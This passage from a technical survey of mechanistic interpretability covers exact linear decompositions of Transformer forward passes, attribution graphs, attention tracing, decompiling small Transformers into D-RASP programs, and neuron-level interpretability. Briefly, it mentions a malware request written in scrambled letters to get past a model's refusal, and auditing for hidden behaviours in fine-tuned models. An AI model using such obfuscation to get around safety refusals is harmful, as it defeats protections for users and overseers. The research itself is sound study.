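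The selected procedure may be linear even though the selection is not. For example, XOR(a, b) can be treated as two tasks on the input a, with b choosing between them. The output is a when b = 0 and 1 − a when b = 1. Each task is an affine function of a, but no affine function of a and b can do both. Someone who keeps the prompt fixed, as Hernandez and colleagues did, could find a matrix for each task, but would find a nonlinear function if they varied the prompt.

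It is unknown how far this extends to Chollet's example, rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and expect that more complex tasks may need more than a single vector.

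## Writing one forward pass as an exact linear system

Researchers can write a Transformer's computation on one text as an exact linear system by fixing its nonlinear factors at the values they took on that text. The resulting matrices are exact for that text, unlike the fitted maps and relation maps of earlier sections, which approximate a model on many inputs. The matrices show how information travelled from the tokens to the output, but they don't explain why the fixed factors had those values, and using them to predict what the model would do if the text changed can give wrong results.

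### Frozen attention and path expansion

Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention blocks and no normalisation, everything else in the second run is matrix multiplication and addition, so the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens.

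One can multiply this function out. Let tⱼ be the token at position j, written as a vector with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. With E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding, a one-layer model's scores after position i are

UE tᵢ + sum over heads h and positions j ≤ i of αʰᵢⱼ · U Oʰ Vʰ E tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues call this step "path expansion" because each term follows one route from a token to the output. The first term goes directly from the current token to the scores, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term passes through one head.

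Two matrices describe each head, and both have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The output-value (OV) circuit, UOVE, gives the effect of attending to a token on the score of every possible next token. The query-key (QK) circuit, EᵀQᵀKE, determines how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but every entry refers to a specific pair of tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do a good deal of copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own score.

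The two circuits also explain some of the model's mistakes. If a head makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after an earlier "keep", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. Its attention depends only on "keep" and the current word, and its effect on the output depends only on "keep" and the next word, so it cannot consider all three words at once.

With two layers of 12 heads, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer. When a path goes through two heads, their attention patterns multiply, as do their OV matrices, so the pair acts like one additional "virtual" head. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

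Virtual heads mattered little in the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The first layer had a more important effect on the second layer's queries and keys, which determine where the second layer's heads attend. For example, an induction head can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". It attends to the earlier "Sally" because the token before "Sally" matches the current token, "Aunt". This requires an earlier head to have copied information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Freezing the attention weights removes this interaction from the linear system, so Elhage and colleagues analyse it separately by expanding the attention scores into paths.

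### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025) extended the method to complete language models with feed-forward blocks and normalisation in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* is a revised version of that paper. The method works because each nonlinear operation in these models can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden freezes A(x) at its value for one text, x*.

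| Operation | Formula | Frozen factor | Factor that stays variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / s(x) | s(x*) | x |
| Swish activation | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x*) | x |
| Gated unit (SwiGLU) | Swish(Wx) · Zx | Swish(Wx*) | Zx |
| Attention | weights(x) · Vx | weights(x*) | Vx |

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A gated unit applies Swish to one linear function of the input and multiplies the result by another linear function of the input.

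In practice, Golden has the software treat the frozen factors as constants when it computes derivatives, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The resulting detached Jacobian has one matrix Jᵢ for each input token. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i, then

output = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ,

where the output is the vector that the unembedding turns into scores. There is no constant term because the method requires linear layers without offsets, which many open models have. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, computing all the matrices takes about ten seconds.

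Ordinary derivatives do not reproduce the output in this way. In normalisation, for example, scaling x by any positive number leaves x/s(x) unchanged, so the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by x gives zero. The detached Jacobian is the identity matrix divided by s(x*), and multiplying it by x* gives the correct output.

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B in a compressed, 4-bit form. The relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit arithmetic, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports an error below 10⁻¹³ for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the precision increases, as one would expect if it came only from rounding.

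To interpret the matrices, Golden used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each term measures the input along a direction v and adds a multiple of a direction u to the output. The stable rank, (s₁² + s₂² + …)/s₁², is 1 if there is only one term and rises as the other terms grow relative to the first. Averaged across 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

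Golden decoded the output directions u with the unembedding and matched the input directions v to the most similar token embeddings. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens. In Qwen 3 14B, the same analysis of each layer's output gave unintelligible tokens in early layers. From about layer 25 it gave words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and later the model's prediction, "only". Some of the lists also included "Saddam" and "Elvis". *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* notes that for 38 of the 100 phrases, the weaker directions in Qwen 3 decoded to related words in other languages, mainly Chinese.

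Exact reconstruction, low rank and a sensible top token are not enough to show that a matrix describes the model's computation. For any input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² reproduces y exactly, has rank one, and has an output direction that decodes to the model's prediction, yet it contains no information about how the model computed y. The detached Jacobian is better evidence of the computation because its factors come from the model's own operations and because it also yields related words that the model did not predict.

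*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* also uses the matrices for steering. At an intermediate layer, it applies the matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the" and mixes the result into the hidden state. Qwen 3 8B then continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden regards this as confirmation that the matrix captures meaning, but the experiment is a pilot with one example for each of three models. If one term dominates the matrix, the matrix's output points along u₁ for almost any input, so the method differs little from adding an ordinary steering vector.

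### Predictions about changed inputs

The detached Jacobian is exact only at the input where Golden computed it. Golden says the matrix is "extremely different" a short distance away, but considers this less of a problem for language models because they receive a limited set of token embeddings and never the points between them. However, saying that "Marin" caused part of an output usually implies something about what would happen if another word replaced it, and the matrix is not exact for that word's embedding.

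A single Swish unit, y = x · sigmoid(x), shows what can go wrong. At x = 2, sigmoid(2) is 0.881, so y is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the linear function 0.881x. The ordinary derivative also includes the change in the sigmoid itself:

sigmoid(2) + 2 · sigmoid(2) · (1 − sigmoid(2)) = 1.091.

| Function | x = 2 | x = 2.1 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.762 | 1.871 | −0.238 |
| Frozen slope: 0.881x | 1.762 | 1.850 | −1.762 |
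| Tangent line: 1.762 + 1.091(x − 2) | 1.762 | 1.871 | −2.602 |
| Derivative times input: 1.091x | 2.182 | 2.291 | −2.182 |

The frozen slope reproduces the output exactly at x = 2 but predicts only about four fifths of the increase between 2 and 2.1, so exact reconstruction at one input does not guarantee correct predictions even for small changes. The tangent line predicts that increase almost perfectly, but its error at x = −2 is even larger than the frozen slope's, so good predictions for small changes may not hold for large ones.

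The last row corresponds to the ordinary Jacobian in Golden's comparison. It does not reproduce the output because it lacks the tangent line's constant term, so this mismatch does not mean that the derivative describes the model less well. For ReLU, the frozen slope and the derivative are equal because the frozen factor stays at 0 or 1 until the input changes sign.

There is more than one way to choose what to freeze. Suppose a gated unit computes Swish(w) · z, with w = 2 and z = 3. The output is Swish(2) × 3 ≈ 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.285.

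| Method | Effect per unit of w | Effect per unit of z | Reconstructed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(w) | 0 | 1.762 | 5.285 |
| Freeze sigmoid(w) · z | 2.642 | 0 | 5.285 |
| Ordinary derivatives | 3.272 | 1.762 | |

A small change to either input, z or w, changes the output. But Golden freezes the whole Swish factor, which makes the output seem to depend only on z, and the second method, which is just as exact, makes it seem to depend only on w. Similarly, freezing the attention weights assigns the whole effect to the content that a head copies and none to the features that determined where it attends.

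### Replacement features and attribution graphs

Even a perfect matrix for a feed-forward block gives little information about which concepts the block combined. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce a block's output using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then froze attention and traced how these features affect one another.

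In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the feature activations aₗ and the reconstructed feed-forward output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ) and ŷₗ = sum over k ≤ ℓ of Dₖₗaₖ,

where W and D are trained matrices. JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and 21.7%.

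When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their original values, and add an error term at every layer and position equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

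An attribution graph shows the resulting system. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The researchers then remove the least influential nodes. By default this leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

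The graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. A single relation matrix like those in the previous section would not distinguish these two contributions.

Graphs for addition also show where the nonlinearity is needed. Suppose one feature had to be active exactly when two digits add up to 5. As with XOR, an affine function followed by a threshold cannot compute this. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which activate features for sums ending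 in 5.

### Error terms and perturbation tests

The replacement reproduces the output exactly by construction. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would do this, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of the feed-forward blocks. The replacement explains less of the computation when more of the graph depends on error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

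In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. In some cases, error terms hide the steps researchers want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms, so they could not find out why the model refused.

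Perturbation tests compare the graph's predictions with the original model's response to a change. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the features for the last digit of the sum but left those for its approximate size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

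More systematically, the researchers compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with the effect of removing it from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of an effect eventually became much less reliable than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes these discrepancies, because it can no longer rescale the hidden state after a change. The Swish unit has the same problem on a small scale, because its frozen factor should have changed along with the input, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

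A cross-layer transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps than the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide a real process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another over several layers.

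Other researchers can test the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for this and said the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since reimplemented the method, and that the library supports models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

### Reopening the attention patterns

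Freezing the attention weights leaves out how the model chose where to attend, which for some prompts is what the researcher wants to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the Aunt Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph showed only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list, but not how the model selected that option.

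Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by breaking down the attention scores. Before the softmax, a score is a product of two hidden states with a fixed matrix between them. If the state at the current position is a sum of features aᵢfᵢ and the state at the earlier position is a sum of features bⱼgⱼ, then, apart from a scaling constant,

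score = sum over i and j of aᵢbⱼ · fᵢᵀQᵀKgⱼ,

plus terms for offsets and reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

The second calculation is impractical with transcoders because the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders to represent the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. As a result, the effects through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, and the graph may apply only to the prompt being studied.

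The method made several previously unexplained cases clearer:

- In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads responded partly to name tokens in general and partly to features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the latter features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".
- In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. Suppressing that feature there and adding it to another option changed the model's choice.
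- When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted, and others if it did not. Exchanging a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the question.

The Aunt Sally experiment also exposed a weakness in tests that keep attention fixed. Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending to a token. Ameisen and colleagues had kept attention patterns fixed during interventions in their case studies, so those experiments could not have detected such compensation.

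The attention weights remain only partly explained. The softmax normalises scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because its score is high or because the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, but they have to find the important negative ones by hand. In the multiple-choice example, they could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

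## Extracting a program from trained weights

Researchers can translate some small trained Transformers into programs of a few lines that give almost the same answers. So far this works mainly for models that learned a single formal task and can handle inputs longer than any they were trained on. Nobody seems to have extracted such a program from a large language model, but several studies from 2026 found that individual neurons in these models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

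### Compiling is the easy direction

Compiling a program into Transformer weights is much easier than extracting one from trained weights. The compiler Tracr does this mechanically for programs written in RASP, a language modelled on Transformer layers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* explains that Tracr stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables and approximates continuous functions to a chosen accuracy.

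Neither compiled nor hand-constructed weights show what training would find. The same study trained small Transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. RASP solutions for these tasks need only one or two layers and one head. The trained models were perfect or nearly perfect at string lengths they had trained on, such as 31 to 40 letters, but almost always failed on longer strings. When copying and swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too early. They got even the beginning wrong when reversing, though these models had one layer and the RASP solution needs two.

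Several groups have recovered RASP programs from weights that Tracr produced, and others have trained modified Transformers designed to be easy to translate into programs. Neither approach shows what an ordinary trained Transformer computes.

### The operations of D-RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a model with ordinary trained weights exactly into a very long program, then removes everything that does not affect its answers. The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

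A D-RASP program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*. At each position, *token* is a vector with a single 1 that marks the token there, and *pos* is a vector with a single 1 that marks the position. Four operations create everything else:

| Operation | Formula | Corresponding part of a Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | score(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ A k(j) | Comparing a query with a key |
| aggregate | v(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) · w(j) | Averaging over positions in an attention head |
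| element-wise operation | v(i) = f(v₁(i), v₂(i), …) | Feed-forward block |
| project | p(i) = A v(i) | Unembedding |

Here q, k, w and v are variables, while the matrix A and the function f are part of the program. The aggregate operation adds up one or more sets of scores and applies a softmax to get the weights. If there are no scores, every position gets the same weight. The last line of a program adds up the projections and turns them into a prediction.

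In the original RASP, a position either selects another or doesn't, whereas D-RASP uses softmax weights, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and so can reproduce a real attention head exactly. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP expresses the same functions as C-RASP, the counting language, if D-RASP leaves out *pos*, rounds its results, and uses only certain values in its matrices.

### An exact translation

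Normalisation is an obstacle to exact translation because its divisor depends on all the entries of the hidden state together, so one cannot separate the contributions of different variables. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that multiplying by a constant instead of dividing would not noticeably change the model's behaviour. In support, they cite Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

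If the assumption holds exactly, every GPT-2-style Transformer has a D-RASP program that computes the same function, and one can write it down from the weights. With E for the embedding matrix and P for the matrix of position vectors, the first hidden state is E·token + P·pos. Inserting this into the formula for an attention score gives four terms:

tokenᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)token + tokenᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pos + posᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)token + posᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pos.

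Each term is one select operation, and the rows and columns of its matrix stand for tokens or positions. The head then averages *token* and *pos* separately, using the same weights for both. The feed-forward block becomes one element-wise operation on all the variables so far. Repeating these steps shows that at every layer

hidden state = C₁v₁ + C₂v₂ + … + Cₘvₘ,

where the v's are variables of the program and the C's are fixed matrices that come from the weights.

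The translation combines the linear and nonlinear descriptions of a Transformer. Fixed matrices carry each variable from one layer to the next, as in the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, while softmax weights and element-wise functions supply the nonlinearity. An attribution graph keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for one prompt, whereas a D-RASP program recomputes them for every input and therefore applies to all inputs.

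### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. It has 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, but 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers and four heads.

Each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads make the number of variables five times as large. The researchers also split each feed-forward block into parts with one input each, which doubles that number. The program therefore starts with 2 variables and has 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 after successive layers. In the last layer, each head needs a select operation for every pair of the 2,000 earlier variables, or 16 million for four heads. By the same formula, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the small GPT-2, would need more than 10²⁶ lines even without splitting its feed-forward blocks.

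Huang and colleagues shorten the program by causal pruning. They attach a trainable gate to each connection in the model. If the gate closes, a learned constant replaces what the connection carried. Training minimises the difference between the pruned and original models' predictions, plus a penalty on the number of open gates. To avoid writing out the full program, they first prune connections between whole heads and blocks, then the paths through what remains, and finally individual select operations. During pruning they also learn the constants that make normalisation linear.

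The researchers then try to replace the learned matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library. For select, the primitives include "the key equals the query" (an identity matrix) and "the key is one position before the query" (an identity matrix shifted by one). For element-wise operations, they include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive works for a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers and then inspect it.

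Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations in the published programs. A program of three or four lines may therefore still contain a large matrix or an unexplained function that a person has to interpret.

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to the same three lines, which matched the original models on at least 98% of inputs. The first line averages the token vectors over all positions so far, which gives the share of each letter. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third applies a softmax. The average weights all positions equally, so the computation before the softmax is the same linear map for every string of a given length. The original model had four layers of attention and feed-forward blocks, but this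 task did not need their nonlinear computation.

### A program for nested brackets

Another program describes a model with one layer, two heads and vectors of 256 numbers. The model reads brackets nested at most four deep and predicts at each position which symbols may come next. With the variables renamed, the whole program is:

| Line | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | shares = aggregate(token), with equal weight on all positions so far |
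| 2 | scores = element-wise operation(shares) |
| 3 | output = project(scores), with an identity matrix |
| 4 | prediction = sigmoid(output), where a positive score means "allowed" |

No primitive matched the function in line 2, so Huang and colleagues used sample inputs to work out what it does. Here *open* and *close* are the shares of the two brackets, and *start* is the share of a marker that begins every string. An opening bracket is allowed if *open* − *close* is less than 4 · *start*, a closing bracket if *open* is greater than *close*, and the end of the string if *open* equals *close*.

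The marker occurs exactly once, so dividing open − close by start gives the number of brackets that are still open. Shares alone show only the proportions of the symbols. The table traces the program on the string "( ) ( ( ( (".

| Symbol just read | start | open | close | Brackets still open | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ( or end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | ( or ) |
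| ) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | ( or end |
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | ( or ) |
| ( | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2 | ( or ) |
| ( | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3 | ( or ) |
| ( | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 | 4 | ) |

The task does not actually require a nonlinear function in line 2. In a valid string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, so three linear scores are enough:

- opening bracket: 3.5 · start − open + close
- closing bracket: open − close − 0.5 · start
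- end of string: 0.5 · start − open + close

Each is positive exactly when the symbol is allowed. The pipeline tries a linear replacement for each element-wise operation, but fits it to the output of the feed-forward block by least squares, so a map that fits poorly might still be close to one that gives the right answers. The nonlinear function in the program therefore reflects how this model was trained, and perhaps the fitting method, but not the difficulty of the task.

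Other programs depend on nonlinear steps. To copy a string in which no token repeats, the model uses an induction head, like the one that completes "Aunt" with "Sally". Fixed attention weights could not copy such a string, because the position to copy from depends on the string. The pipeline found the induction head automatically, using only primitives. In the program for sorting numbers, attention gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an element-wise operation then keeps only the strongest candidate.

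### Which models can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on longer inputs. They considered a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the pruned program made the same predictions as the model at every position that counted in training. In the table, a model is listed as generalising if it solved at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

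| Type of task | Models that generalised | Successfully decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Every algorithmic task had a generalising model except parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The results support the conjecture that Transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that generalising models often run such programs internally.

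Whether a model generalises does not perfectly predict whether it can be decompiled. The researchers trained ten models with different random seeds on each of eight tasks. They decompiled at least three models that had missed the 90% mark on long inputs, and failed with at least three that had reached it. The comparison also disadvantages models that do not generalise, because a program has to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs. The researchers therefore took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and required the program to match the model only on short inputs. Three passed the first stage of decompilation. For the other three, making normalisation linear still eliminated nearly all agreement with the original model.

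Normalisation was also the obstacle for all five formal-language models that generalised but could not be decompiled. These models depend on it, even though it looks like the most harmless nonlinear step in a Transformer. One of the five handles brackets nested up to three deep, but the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so a failure does not show that the task is complicated.

The 90% criterion applies before the last simplifications, which can reduce the match. The match fell from 94% to 86% for one program that counts upwards, and from 92% to 80% for one that finds the majority in three interleaved strings.

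All of these models are tiny compared with a language model. Their vectors have at most 256 numbers, their vocabularies have at most about 150 symbols, and they learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Most current language models represent positions differently, and a matrix with a row and a column for each of 50,000 tokens is much harder to inspect. Each model also learned only one task. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, which also has to store grammar and world knowledge. They think language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found induction heads in language models, but Huang and colleagues have not tested this.

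### Do two models run the same program?

After pruning, ten models trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all ten yielded the same program. A D-RASP program does not record which layer or head performs an operation, so models with different connections can have the same program. For reversing a string, however, nine decompiled models gave four different programs, so the task and architecture do not determine the program. Two models trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats also gave different programs. One used a variable with an entry for every possible triple of tokens, while the other used only select and aggregate.

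Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models without extracting a program from either. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they create variants of each model by changing components that do not affect its answers on the task. Then they check whether each model's hidden states are more similar, up to a linear transformation, to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. In each of n rounds they make this comparison once for each model, and s counts how often a model is at least as close to its own variant. The result is

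congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both models are always closer to their own variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the outcome is like tossing a coin, s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. Each program had 100 Transformer variants. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting programs and those that look for duplicates.

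Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families solve this task differently. If a large model is equivalent to a small one, researchers could study the small one instead. But to create the variants, researchers first have to know which components matter for the task, and Sun and Toneva took this from earlier studies.

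### Readable neurons in large models

In an informal note, Chris Olah compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the activations to its memory, and neurons or feature directions to its variables. In D-RASP, the variables have a clear meaning because they consist of tokens and positions. For large models, researchers have had to look for variables, usually by training sparse autoencoders or transcoders, because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. (A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block.)

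Several studies from 2026 question whether this detour is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can have different roles. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

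Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts grew from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

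Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its output is linear in its activation, although the activation depends nonlinearly on the input. The researchers interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

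*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict their behaviour. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has little in common with what activates the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

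Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these expert blocks to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post did not test whether neurons have one main job, so it does not contradict Cammarata's estimate.

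Readable neurons would give researchers names for many of a program's variables, but a program also needs rules that connect the variables and hold for every input. Researchers would have to know which combinations of other variables activate each neuron and what determines where each attention head attends. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, but a list of 286,000 named neurons for a single token is still very different from a three-line program. D-RASP programs can be short because they treat a whole feed-forward block as one function, whose description does not grow with the number of neurons.

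Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher can therefore know what the neurons represent without having a short rule for how the model retrieves the fact. The 28 units that Feucht and colleagues found for addition in Llama 3.1 8B are closer to a short program, but they cover only one operation.

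Many practical uses do not require a program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

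## Checking that a description is faithful to the model

A program, a matrix or a set of features can reproduce a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. To test a description, researchers change a value inside the model and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. The test relies on a map that translates the model's hidden states into the variables of the description. It proves little unless the map is restricted to a simple form, such as a rotation, because an arbitrarily complicated map can make almost any network appear to run almost any algorithm.

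### The interchange test

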